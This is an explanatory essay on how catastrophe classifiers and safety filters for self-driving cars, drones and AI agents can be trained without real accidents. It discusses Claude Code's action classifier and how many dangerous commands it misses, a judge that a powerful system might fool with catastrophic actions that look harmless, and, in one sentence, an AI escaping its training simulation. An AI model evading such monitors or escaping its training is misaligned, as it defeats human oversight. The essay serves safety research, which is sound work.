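# Learning to predict catastrophes without ever experiencing them

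## What a catastrophe classifier does and why its examples are missing

A catastrophe classifier is a learned model that takes a situation, or a situation and a proposed action, and outputs how likely a catastrophe is to follow. Engineers want such models as a check on self-driving cars, robots and AI programs that run commands on computers. Training them is difficult because a learned model needs examples of what it has to recognise, and every real example of a catastrophe is an accident that must not be allowed to happen.

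Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the *agent*, learns by trial and error. At any moment the agent is in some *state*, which for a car would be the position and speed of the car and everything nearby. When the agent takes an *action*, such as braking, the world moves to a new state and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well it is doing. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. The policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights so that the chosen actions earn more reward.

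### Scores and thresholds

The classifier checks each action the policy proposes before the system carries it out. It gives the state and the action a score between 0 and 1, and if the score exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the action and substitutes a safer one. Engineers call a component that checks and replaces actions in this way a safety filter. The classifier learns to score actions from labelled examples, both positive ones ("catastrophic" or "unsafe") and safe ones.

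A catastrophe classifier can pass a catastrophic case as safe (a false negative) or block a safe case (a false positive). Whoever sets the threshold chooses how many of each to accept. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 100 of which would end in catastrophe, a base rate of 1%. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| Block if the score exceeds | Catastrophes blocked | Catastrophes let through (false negatives) | Safe actions blocked (false positives) | Safe actions allowed |
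|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70 | 30 | 20 | 9,880 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 200 | 9,700 |
| 0.1 | 99 | 1 | 1,500 | 8,400 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 stops nine more catastrophes but blocks 1,300 more safe actions, and one catastrophe still gets through. A better classifier would make fewer errors at every threshold, but as long as some safe actions score higher than some catastrophic ones, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error. The base rate also matters, because when catastrophes are rarer, a larger share of the blocked actions are safe. If only one of the 10,000 actions were catastrophic, the lowest threshold would still block about 1,500 safe ones. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier on human blocking decisions in Atari video games. In *Trial without Error*, they suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent is free enough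 to learn its task.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, shows the same trade-off in a working system. A classifier, itself a language model, checks the agent's riskier actions before they run. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier's fast first stage, which is instructed to lean towards blocking, stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones on its own. Adding a slower second stage, which re-examines the actions flagged by the first, reduced the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%.

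Whether such a miss rate is tolerable depends on the alternative. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later test in which 1,053 paid testers each met one planted dangerous command among routine requests for approval. The testers refused it 143 times, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands. The classifier did much better than inattentive people, but it still missed 116 commands, which is far too many for an outcome that must never happen.

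### Catastrophes and merely bad results

Paul Christiano (2016), in *Learning with catastrophes*, defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. In his model, one catastrophe in real use means that the whole system has failed, so he grades a learning method separately on the probability of catastrophe and the reward it earns if none occurs. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only reward, so a terrible outcome is just a low reward that enough good outcomes can outweigh.

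Saunders and colleagues apply the same standard to the training period. They accept that a car may perform badly while it learns, for example by driving too slowly, but it must not hit pedestrians, even on its first day.

Catastrophes also differ in how late one can still avert them. In the video game Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Saunders and colleagues defined a catastrophe as the paddle entering a zone at the bottom of the screen. The agent can avoid this at the last moment by moving up, and an overseer needs no skill at the game to see when it must. By contrast, just before the ball goes past, the agent often can no longer avoid losing the point, because it made the decisive mistake hundreds of frames earlier.

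This distinction affects how actions should be labelled. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) labels an action unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state in the next step. This works well for the forbidden zone in Pong but fails for the lost point, because the point has not yet been lost in the state right after the decisive mistake. The definition could be repaired by counting a state as unsafe once the catastrophe can no longer be avoided, but whoever labels the actions would then have to know which states those are, and that is most of what the classifier was supposed to learn.

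### Learning danger by suffering it

An agent ordinarily learns that an action is catastrophic by taking it, or one much like it, and receiving a large penalty. "Intrinsic fear" is a well-known attempt to learn more from each such accident. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first posted in 2016) adds a danger model to a deep Q-network. A deep Q-network is an agent whose network estimates the total reward still to come for each state and action (the Q-value), and which usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

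1. The agent acts, and stores every step in a memory of past experience from which it trains.
2. When a catastrophe occurs, the program copies the last few states before it into a separate "danger" store. The number of states copied is the *fear radius*. Earlier states from the same episode go into a "safe" store.
3. After each turn, a second network, the fear model, trains on a sample drawn half from the danger store, with the label 1, and half from the safe store, with the label 0. Its output F estimates how likely the current state is to lead to catastrophe within the fear radius.
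4. The agent's training target for an action changes from "reward now plus best estimated reward later" to that sum minus λF, where F is the fear score of the next state and λ sets how heavily fear counts.

The fear model makes dangerous states less attractive rather than blocking anything, so the agent learns to turn away before it reaches them. Because half of its training examples show danger, F is not a true probability and will overstate danger in a world where danger is rare. This does little harm when steering the agent. Lipton and colleagues prove that if the best policy enters the danger zone with probability at most ε, a perfect fear model reduces the agent's average reward by at most λε.

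The simplest test by Lipton and colleagues is a game called Adventure Seeker, in which a player walks left or right on a hill, earns more the higher it stands, and dies if it steps off the edge. A plain Q-network soon learns to stop short of the edge, but with further training it ends up always walking right. Every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a short fear radius gave erratic results. On the bad runs, the fear model flagged exactly the last five moves before the fall, too late to correct the cart. The researchers widened the radius to 20. Results on Atari games were more mixed. In Seaquest, the agent with intrinsic fear scored higher than the plain one but died about as often.

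The plain agent needed help even though it had already fallen off the hill and been penalized, because a network forgets what stops appearing in its training data. Once the agent has learned to avoid the edge, falls vanish from its recent experience and the updates concern only ordinary states. Nothing then stops its estimates near the edge from drifting back up, and it falls again. A bigger penalty does not help, because the penalty disappears from the data along with the falls.

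Saunders and colleagues tested this explanation in Pong. They took an agent that had mastered the game, used a filter to block it from entering the forbidden zone, and counted how often it tried. While it kept learning, it made about 12 attempts per thousand games, despite a heavy penalty for each. When they switched learning off, the rate dropped to 3, and it dropped to zero when the agent also stopped choosing its actions partly at random. When they removed the randomness but let learning continue, the rate rose to 79, so random exploration cannot be the main cause.

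Newer algorithms still have this problem. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on a sequence of tasks during which it must never tip over a coffee mug. With a standard safe-learning algorithm, violations jumped when the task changed from a faucet to a button, although the rule about the mug stayed the same, and they jumped again when the button task returned. A variant designed to protect earlier learning avoided the jumps, but it succeeded at only 14% of the tasks, compared with 85% for the standard algorithm. Anisimov and colleagues can guarantee, in small grid worlds, that retraining never erases safe behaviour on the original task, but their method requires a function that already labels every action in every state as safe or unsafe.

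So there is a good case for keeping knowledge of danger in a separate classifier with its own permanent store of examples, as intrinsic fear does. But someone still has to collect the examples, and Lipton and colleagues took theirs from their agents' deaths, which are harmless in an Atari game.

### What rarity costs

One might hope to get by on the few accidents that happen anyway. The arithmetic is discouraging. Suppose each case (a mile of driving, say, or one run of a program) ends in catastrophe with probability p, independently of the others, and somebody observes N cases. The number of catastrophes has mean Np and variance Np(1 − p). Dividing the observed number by N gives an estimate of p with standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/N), and dividing that by p gives the relative error:

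relative error = √((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np) for small p.

Np is the expected number of catastrophes in N cases. For a relative error of 10%, it has to be 100, which takes a billion cases if p is one in ten million. *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) gives the same rule as N = 1/(pδ²), where δ is the relative error. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Unseen*, derive it as a lower limit on N for any unbiased method that uses only the record of which cases ended in a crash. They put the probability of a crash in any one time step of driving between one in a billion and one in a million. The same calculation applies to rare outputs of language models. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) gives about 10¹¹ runs for 10% precision when p is one in a billion.

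The United States had 1.26 road deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles in 2023, as Li and colleagues report, so 100 deaths correspond to roughly eight billion miles. The largest study of everyday driving in their survey followed 3,100 drivers for 33 million miles, which at the national rate would include fewer than one death on average. Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* that autonomous vehicles would need hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability by test driving alone.

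A classifier has to do more than measure a rate. It must learn what the cases before an accident have in common, and the same scarcity leaves it few positive examples. Liu and Feng (2022) work out the effect on training in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. A network learns by averaging small corrections computed from individual examples. If only one example in a million bears on danger, the average over all the data has, under a simplifying assumption, at least a million times the variance of an average over the relevant examples alone, which obscures the useful signal. With a million safe cases for every dangerous one, a model that rates everything as safe is right 99.9999% of the time.

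Lipton and colleagues sample half of each batch from a store of accidents, which deals with the imbalance but does not add variety. If the store holds a dozen accidents, the network trains on the same dozen repeatedly and may learn little about others. Liu and Feng propose adding near misses to the store, meaning real events that came close to an accident.

The shortage of dangerous examples also makes a classifier harder to test. Anthropic had 10,000 ordinary actions for measuring false positives for Claude Code, but only 52 real dangerous ones for measuring misses. The second set is small because the agent must attempt something dangerous in a real session, and somebody must catch it and label it. A miss rate of 17% on 52 actions is nine misses, and a standard 95% confidence interval around it runs from about 9% to 30%.

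The positive examples therefore have to come from somewhere other than catastrophes in real use. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) uses a few image sequences to teach a simulated agent to fear deadly states. Other researchers use crashes in simulators, near misses, and precursor events, in which some but not all of the failures behind an accident occurred. Examples can also come from human judgements of hypothetical states, failures predicted by a learned model of the world, demonstrations of safe behaviour and, for language-model agents, accidents with emulated tools. Each of these methods relies on an assumption instead of experience, for example that a simulator's crashes resemble real ones, or that people can recognise a fatal state that nobody has visited.

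## When danger can be learned without being suffered

An agent that learns only from its own actions cannot tell which untried actions would cause an accident. This observation rests on a general argument that no learning method can be guaranteed to avoid every catastrophe unless it gets information from a source other than its own trials. Every substitute for real accidents works by making one of that argument's premises false.

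### The argument, premise by premise

1. The agent learns what an action does only by taking it.
2. Until the agent has taken an action, everything it has observed is compatible with the action being harmless and with its being disastrous.
3. Sooner or later the agent has to take an action it has not tried.
4. A disaster cannot be undone or made up for later.

If all four hold, no rule for choosing actions can guarantee safety. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent must choose between two actions without knowing which leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and which to low reward forever (Hell). Suppose two worlds differ only in which action is the bad one. Because the agent has seen nothing yet, it must choose action 1 with the same probability in both. Whatever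 that probability is, the agent has at least a 50% chance of ending up in Hell in at least one of the worlds. More computing power would not help, because the worlds look identical until the agent has chosen.

An agent can still learn by trial and error not to repeat a catastrophe. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) has this more modest aim, a shield being a safety filter. Even this is hard when the decisive mistake comes long before the disaster, as with the lost point in Pong. The paper suggests running a simulator backwards from the accident until it reaches the action that made the accident unavoidable.

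A chemist who refuses to handle a new compound without gloves is being sensible, even though nobody has ever been exposed to it and so nobody has learned by trial whether it is poisonous. At least one of the premises must therefore be false for chemists.

The chemist has read about other people's poisonings, has had teachers, and can test the compound on cells in a dish, so the claim that one learns only from one's own trials is false here. The claim that the evidence is compatible with either outcome does hold as a matter of logic, because a compound that shares a reactive group with known nerve agents could still be harmless. The chemist gets past this by assuming that similar molecules do similar things. That assumption is usually true, but relying on it is occasionally fatal.

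Much of what chemists know about poisons comes from cases in which related compounds poisoned people, so the example of the chemist doesn't refute the argument. It does show that the experience can be someone else's and can involve a different compound.

### Leaving the bottle closed

The chemist can also decline to open the bottle, which makes the third premise false. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study how well an agent with this option can do when it has nobody to ask. For each input, the agent either commits, meaning that it follows an existing policy, or abstains and earns 0. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. An input's unfamiliarity is its distance from the conditions the policy was built for, and the reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance. The agent's *regret* is the reward that the best choices would have earned minus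 the reward it earned.

Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent must observe before it commits. An agent that always commits on its first input can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough to make the average distance infinite. Standard algorithms commit on the first input because they begin by trying every option once.

They also prove that caution has limits. Suppose the agent faces T inputs, all at distance T, and committing always earns 1 in one world and 1 − LT in another. An agent that never commits misses out on a total of T in the first world, while an agent that commits even once takes a huge loss of LT − 1 in the second, so no rule does well in both.

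When the inputs come from a fixed distribution, an agent can learn from its mistakes without suffering a catastrophe. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm commits only inside a trusted region, where the bound L keeps any mistake survivable, and it stops committing in any part of the region where the results have been clearly bad. Its average regret per round goes to zero. But the method depends on abstaining being safe, which it isn't for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

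Most learning theory instead drops the fourth premise by assuming that the agent starts afresh after each episode or can always return to any state it has left. Some work compares the agent only with what was still achievable from its current state. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues point out that an agent in Hell is doing perfectly well by that standard, because all its remaining actions are equally bad. These approaches don't help when the outcome must not happen even once.

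### A judge who answers only beforehand

In Christiano's model in *Learning with catastrophes*, information about catastrophes comes from a judge. An agent acts over a series of episodes, each of which produces a transcript of what it observed and did. The judge can decide whether any transcript is catastrophic, including made-up ones, so training can begin before the agent has done anything in the real world. Once the agent is acting, however, it cannot consult the judge, because there is no time for a person to review each action.

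The judge should call a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible enough to expect it to cope with them. The agent aims to earn as much reward as the best policy that never makes such a decision.

Given unlimited access to the judge, Christiano can "harden" any learning algorithm by running a loop before each episode:

1. Run the agent in every possible environment and show the judge the transcripts.
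2. If one of them is catastrophic, add it to the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and return to step 1.

The loop ends because each catastrophic transcript is a case the learner got wrong, and a competent learner makes only a limited number of mistakes before it settles on a policy that never fails. Christiano's bound on the number of transcripts added is the time needed to learn the best catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes. When a search finds no catastrophic transcript, the agent is safe in every possible environment, including the real one.

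Step 1 is impractical. If the agent can observe any of ten things at each timestep and an episode lasts 20 timesteps, there are 10²⁰ sequences of observations to try. Trying a billion a second would take about three thousand years, and a single camera image can take far more than ten forms. Christiano suggests replacing the exhaustive search with an adversary trained to find failures, which is feasible but may miss some.

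The judge may also fail. Christiano accepts that a powerful system could take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a person, and says the judge should then be a team of humans and AI that is more competent than the system being trained.

In the comments on the post, Rohin Shah objected to a different assumption, that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. If the environment can do anything a computer program could, and the judge looks only at outcomes, then for any observation the judge would call catastrophic, some environment produces it regardless of what the agent does. No policy then avoids catastrophe in every environment. Shah suggested either limiting what the environment can do or having the judge consider the agent's actions as well as the outcome, which probably means asking whether the actions would *knowably* cause something bad.

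Another commenter, rmoehn, replied that Christiano's judge does see actions, and that the two conditions for a catastrophic label already cover the point. Shah answered that the goal has then changed from preventing all catastrophes to preventing those the agent could have foreseen, and that the post should say that the judge must be able to tell the difference. This seems right, and rmoehn agreed. Narrowing the goal makes little difference for a classifier, because it has no more information than the agent and could not have flagged an unforeseeable accident anyway.

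A third commenter, avturchin, proposed training a catastrophe classifier, a separate network that predicts the judge's verdicts, for the agent to consult when there is no time to ask the judge. avturchin also recommended choosing plans whose small variations also pass, so that a car does not skid between two pedestrians because the network happened to approve that one trajectory.

### Rehearsing the catastrophe

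Christiano's judge makes it safe to examine failures but gives no guidance on where to look for them. *Online Learning 2*, a post describing an idea of Jessica Taylor's, calculates how much a rough guess about where to look helps. It uses a *bandit* problem, named after slot machines, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among K fixed options, or "arms". Here each arm is a complete way of making decisions. During an exploration phase, the learner may pick catastrophic arms because the catastrophes are simulated or human overseers merely evaluate them. It then has to choose one arm for real use.

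The payoff of an arm is its reward, which is at most b, minus its risk of catastrophe divided by a small number τ, the risk tolerance. If τ is one in a million, a certain catastrophe costs a million units. To find an arm within ε of the best with probability 1 − δ, a standard algorithm needs a number of trials proportional to

K(b + 1/τ)² ln(1/δ)/ε².

The 1/τ makes this enormous. Most trials show nothing, because the inputs that cause trouble hardly ever come up.

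Now give the learner a guess about which inputs are risky. The guess may be poor, but it must contain a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives every input at least 1/a of the probability that the true distribution of risky inputs gives it. The learner draws test inputs from the guess and weights the results to correct for having looked in the dangerous places too often. It also caps the penalty for risk. The cap is harmless because the model assumes that some arm carries no risk at all, so any arm that reaches the cap has already lost to that one. The number of trials is now proportional to

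K(b + a(ε + b))² ln(1/δ)/ε²,

from which τ has disappeared. With b = 1, ε = 0.1, τ at one in a million and a guess that is off by a factor of a hundred, the second formula gives about 80 million times fewer trials than the first.

That is a strong result for a bad guess, but even a grain of truth is not easy to get. The guess has to cover every risky input for every arm, and overlooking a single kind of accident makes *a* infinite. *Online Learning 2* acknowledges this difficulty and two others. The learner has to know how often each input will occur in real use, and the two phases have to stay separate, so the method would not work for an AI system that could escape its training simulation.

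### Asking for help

A mentor who knows more than the agent can also stay available while it works. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) ask in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* whether an agent can learn safely from such a mentor and gradually stop needing one.

In each of T rounds the agent sees an input x and either acts or asks. If it asks, the mentor shows it what to do. Each action has a payoff μ between 0 and 1, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The probability of getting through all T rounds is the product of the payoffs, and the regret compares the two products:

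regret = ∏ μ(x, mentor's action) − ∏ μ(x, agent's action).

The agent never sees the payoffs, because in reality one can observe whether a crash happened but not how likely it was. Plaut, Zhu and Russell want both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks to go to zero as T grows. This is much stricter than the usual standard in learning theory, which requires only that *average* regret go to zero. An agent that crashes a thousand times in a million rounds does well by that standard.

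The agent must also be able to transfer knowledge between inputs, an assumption the paper calls local generalization. If the mentor recommended an action for input x′, then taking that action for x is at most L × (distance between x and x′) worse than doing what the mentor would do for x.

Even with this assumption, an agent that rarely asks for help cannot, in general, be sure of avoiding catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the agent asks in a vanishing share of rounds, its worst-case regret goes to 1, which means it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

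The proof divides the inputs, numbers between 0 and 1, into many small sections. There are two actions, and in each section one of them, chosen arbitrarily, is safe throughout. The other is slightly risky in the middle of the section and safe at its edges, so the payoffs never change faster than L allows, and the agent can't learn anything about one section from another. If there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, L = 1, and the agent asks a thousand times, it never gets an answer in at least 9,000 sections. It can only guess in those, so it will be wrong in roughly 450,000 rounds. Each wrong action carries an average risk of one in 40,000, but together they leave the agent about one chance in 77,000 of avoiding catastrophe.

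This case is hopeless because the mentor's behaviour has no pattern. The positive theorem requires one. The agent has to know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and the class must not be too rich. One measure of richness is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs for which every possible assignment of actions matches some policy in the class. Rules of the form "brake if the gap is shorter than c metres" have VC dimension 1, because no such rule brakes for a long gap but not for a shorter one. In the proof above, the VC dimension equals the number of sections and grows without limit.

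A class with finite VC dimension suffices if the inputs are reasonably spread out. If an adversary may choose each input after seeing the agent's earlier answers, the class must have finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition. These are the standard conditions for learning when catastrophes are impossible, so an agent with a mentor and local generalization can learn in a dangerous world whatever it could learn in a harmless one.

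The algorithm is simple to describe:

1. Keep a weight for each candidate policy. In occasional rounds chosen at random, ask the mentor and lower the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
2. In the other rounds, draw a policy according to the weights and see which action it proposes.
3. If the mentor has recommended that action for some nearby input, take it. Otherwise ask.

The weights limit how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do, and the check for nearby inputs limits how much harm each departure can do. The total risk is at most the product of these two limits, which shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

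The share of rounds in which the agent asks for help shrinks very slowly. If n numbers describe an input, the bound on requests for help over T rounds grows like T to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2). Ignoring constants, a million rounds would allow 100,000 requests with n = 1 and about 720,000 with n = 10. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extend the result to agents whose actions permanently change their situation and that must earn reward as well as stay safe. They describe their bounds as only barely better than constant supervision when n is large, and suggest that starting with a set of recorded data could improve them considerably. The theorems establish that safe learning is possible in principle, but they don't yet provide a practical method.

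### When similar cases differ

Local generalization relies on similarity, as the chemist did when comparing molecules, and it can fail in the same way, because similar things can differ in how dangerous they are. Methanol differs from ethanol, the alcohol people drink, by only one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms, but a small glass of it can blind or kill.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues raise a medical example in which an agent reads X-rays. Its mentor has told it to leave a 2.9 mm spot alone, and the next patient has a spot of 3.1 mm. The agent does not ask for help, because it treats any spot within 0.25 mm of one it has seen as familiar. If risk rises gently with size and L is 0.01 per millimetre, copying the earlier advice lowers the probability of avoiding disaster by at most 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, which may be tolerable.

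Suppose instead that the risk jumps at 3 mm. The mentor would have operated safely on the second patient, while leaving the spot alone carries a 30% chance of death. The agent still treats the case as familiar and does not ask, but now its mistake raises the chance of death by 0.3. For local generalization to hold between these two spots, L would have to be at least 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. For spots of 2.99 and 3.01 mm, it would have to be at least 15. The required L grows without limit as the spots on either side of 3 mm get closer in size, so no value of L is large enough and the guarantee does not apply.

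Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues answer that a better description of the inputs would place the two spots far apart, for instance by recording whether a spot exceeds 3 mm. They add that the agent doesn't need this description as long as it can detect unfamiliar cases. But the detector would need information that 3.1 mm is unfamiliar and 2.9 mm is not, and anyone who could supply it would already know where the danger begins. Plaut and colleagues list perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs among their paper's limitations and call it a major open problem.

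### What each substitute has to assume

An agent can learn about accidents in a simulator without anyone being hurt, provided the simulator accurately reproduces what causes real accidents. The bandit result shows that a simulator can be useful even if it gets the frequency of an accident badly wrong, but an agent cannot learn anything from it about an accident it never produces. Evans argues in *Safe RL + Human Intervention* that simulations are insufficient because humans are hard to simulate. This is a serious problem for a car, but less so for a robot working behind a fence.

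To learn from near misses, one has to assume that they share their causes with accidents. Their fidelity is not in question, because they are real events. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues mention someone who becomes careful about food after a serious but survivable bout of food poisoning. The lesson applies to deadly food only if that food spoils in similar ways, and a danger with no mild form produces no near misses to learn from.

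Human judges can label situations that nobody has been in, as they did in DeepMind's (2019) work on agents that do not know where the unsafe states are. The judges must be able to recognise danger from a description or picture. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how accurate they need to be. If a person's estimate of every action's long-run value is within β of the truth, that person can block actions so that the best one always remains available and no permitted action is more than 4β worse than it. In their test world, the reward is −200 for falling into lava and 1 for reaching the goal. An overseer whose estimates are off by at most 10 will therefore always block the lava, but with errors of 60 the guarantee no longer rules it out.

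Learning from demonstrations requires people who avoid the danger and some way of telling why they avoided what they did. A driver who never turns down a certain street may know that the bridge is out, or may have no reason to go there. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* stresses that many different rewards can explain the same expert behaviour. *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* criticises an earlier guarantee for relying on an adviser who never takes an action that loses long-term value, which can be too much to ask. Where a catastrophe could strike at any moment, every delay loses some long-term value, so such an adviser would already have to know the best way to prevent the catastrophe.

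## Crashes produced in a simulator

In a simulator, engineers can crash a drone as often as they like, put it back where it was just before the crash and try something else. A real accident shows only what one action led to. A simulator that engineers build by hand, from 3D models and equations of motion, can give a label to every action the drone could have taken. The procedure is short:

1. Place the vehicle in some state.
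2. Try each action in turn, resetting the vehicle to the same state every time.
3. Record which actions end in a collision within the next few steps.

### Flying on simulated pictures

In *CAD2RL*, Sadeghi and Levine (2016) gave an early demonstration that this works on a real machine. They used no real images in training a network to fly a small drone along indoor corridors with a single colour camera. The network divides the camera picture into a grid of 41 by 41 cells, each representing the action of flying towards that part of the picture, and scores all 1,681 actions at once.

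The network first learned to recognise free space. For each cell, the simulator traced a one-metre line from the drone in that cell's direction and labelled the cell according to whether the line hit anything. These labels are easy to compute but are a poor measure of danger, because a drone heading for a wall a metre away may still have time to turn, and a clear path may lead into a narrow dead end.

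The main stage of training therefore used the outcomes of simulated flights. Sadeghi and Levine placed the drone at a random position in a simulated hallway, facing a random direction, and ran a short flight, or *rollout*, for each of the 1,681 actions. In each rollout, the drone took the action and then followed its current policy for a few steps. At each step it earned 1 if it was beyond a threshold distance from the nearest obstacle, less the closer it got within that distance, and 0 if it collided, which ended the rollout. The network learned to predict the total, with later steps counting for less. They then repeated the process with the improved policy. Nobody could do this with a real drone, which would have to start from the same spot 1,681 times and crash on many of the attempts.

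A network trained on computer graphics might still fail to recognise a real wall. Sadeghi and Levine addressed this by varying the graphics rather than making them realistic. They built nine training hallways by hand, covered the walls with randomly chosen textures such as wood, carpet and stone, placed and aimed the lights at random, and varied the furniture. Because colour and lighting change constantly, they don't help locate obstacles, so the network has to rely on geometry, which real corridors share with the simulated ones.

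They then flew a real drone in two university buildings and compared the full network with the free-space network from the start of training. In one building, where each network flew about 163 metres, the full network had 6 collisions and the free-space network had 13. In the other, which had narrower corridors, glossy walls and stronger air currents, the counts were 4 and 7 over about 54 metres. Both networks had learned from simulated images alone, so the difference reflects what the rollouts added to the free-space labels. However, the combined totals of 10 and 20 collisions are small, and two equally good networks would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten. The full network also still collided about once every 27 metres in the easier building.

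On another flight, the drone crashed into a glass door that reflected the hallway. The random wall textures had included glass, but nothing in the training hallways produced a reflection like that. Varying the textures and lights had made the network robust to changes in both, but it could not prepare the network for an effect that the simulator left out.

Sadeghi and Levine also tested whether more realistic training images would work better. They trained four networks to mark free space in a picture and scored them on 620 real photographs, using a depth camera to determine the correct answers. The network trained on randomised hallways did much better than one trained on a detailed scan of a real hallway, even though that hallway was in one of the buildings where they took the test photographs. The scan covered only one hallway, so the greater variety of shapes in the artificial hallways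 may explain part of the gap. But the randomised network also did better than one trained on the same nine artificial hallways with fixed textures and lighting, so randomising the appearance helped even when the shapes were the same.

### Putting the sensor's faults into the simulator

If engineers know about an effect that the simulator lacks, they can add it. Nguyen, Fyhn and colleagues (2022), in *Motion Primitives-based Navigation Planning using Deep Collision Prediction*, trained a drone's collision predictor on about 1.5 million simulated examples. The drone used a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view. Shiny surfaces often leave gaps in the camera's data, and these gaps can look like openings. The researchers added simulated obstacles with holes that were barely large enough for the drone or too small for it, so that the predictor learned to avoid such openings.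 The drone later flew 110 metres through a dark, narrow mine, and the researchers credit training on these obstacles with keeping it from steering into a fence.

They also got more examples of collisions from each crash. Their network predicts collisions for a whole sequence of commands at a time. If the drone hits a wall after the fourth command, the later commands don't affect the outcome, so the researchers replaced them with random ones and labelled every new sequence as a collision too. They generated enough of these to make collisions about as common in the data as safe sequences.

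The network identified 97.4% of collisions in simulated examples not used in training. That figure is a poor guide to flights under other conditions. In a simulated course with familiar obstacles and perfect speed readings, the drone completed all 20 flights without a collision. Nguyen and colleagues then introduced unfamiliar obstacles and speed readings that were wrong by one metre per second, and the drone crashed in all 20 flights. A version that allowed for errors in the readings and the network, and preferred actions that looked safe despite those possible errors, crashed in 10.

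### Learning from weaker agents

Collisions are easy to collect from a drone that tries every direction, but failures of a well-trained agent are much harder to collect because they are rare. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. Training took about 300,000 episodes, and a typical finished agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. Someone who tested it for another 300,000 episodes would have a 6.5% chance of seeing no falls. Training a classifier requires many examples of falls, so collecting them from the finished agent would take far more episodes than training the agent did.

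Uesato and colleagues collected falls from earlier versions of the agent, which fall more often and whose falls were already recorded during training. They trained a network on the last 200,000 episodes of the agent's training to predict a fall from the starting pose, the stage of training, and the amount of random noise the program was adding to the agent's actions. To predict falls by the finished agent, they set the stage to the end of training and the noise to zero. This gives a function f(x), the predicted probability that the finished agent falls when it starts from pose x.

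The simplest use of f is to look for failures. The tester draws 10,000 random starting poses, runs the agent only from the one with the highest f, and repeats until the agent falls. For the median humanoid agent this took 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing. This cut the search from about three days of computing time to six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. For a simulated racing car that must not touch the wall, the median dropped from 1,000 episodes to 5.

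The same function can speed up the measurement of how often the agent fails. Let D(x) be how often a starting condition x occurs naturally and q(x) how often the tester uses it. A tester who favours dangerous conditions will see too many failures, and corrects for this by counting a failure at x as D(x)/q(x) of a failure. The estimate is then right on average for any q that leaves out no condition from which the agent can fail. A good q also keeps the estimate from varying much between tests. The variance grows with

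∫ D(x)² f(x)/q(x) dx,

and this is smallest when q(x) is proportional to D(x)√f(x). In practice the tester draws x as it naturally occurs, keeps it with probability √f(x), and runs the agent only on the conditions kept.

Suppose one starting pose in 1,000 is hard and makes the agent fall 1% of the time, while from any other pose it falls once in a million tries. Random testing would produce a fall about once in 91,000 episodes. Weighting each pose by the square root of its fall probability, 0.1 for hard poses and 0.001 for the others, raises the share of hard poses among the tests from 0.1% to 9%. A fall then occurs about once in 1,100 episodes, and each fall from a hard pose is counted as 0.011 of a fall to correct for the oversampling.

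For the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes to be 95% sure that their estimate was within a factor of three of the true value, while random testing needed 510,000.

This approach relies on weak and strong agents failing in similar places. Uesato and colleagues describe an ideal case in which the failure probability is a product, f(x, θ) = g(x)h(θ), where g measures how hard the starting condition is and h how fragile the agent is. A weak agent that fails a thousand times as often as a strong one supplies a thousand times as many examples from which to learn g. Those examples provide little information about the strong agent's h, but searching for failures and estimating the failure rate don't require it. For a given agent h is a constant, and multiplying f by a constant changes neither the ranking of starting conditions nor the final estimate. A safety filter that compares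 the predicted failure probability with a fixed threshold does depend on the constant, which is one form of the problem of correcting for base rates.

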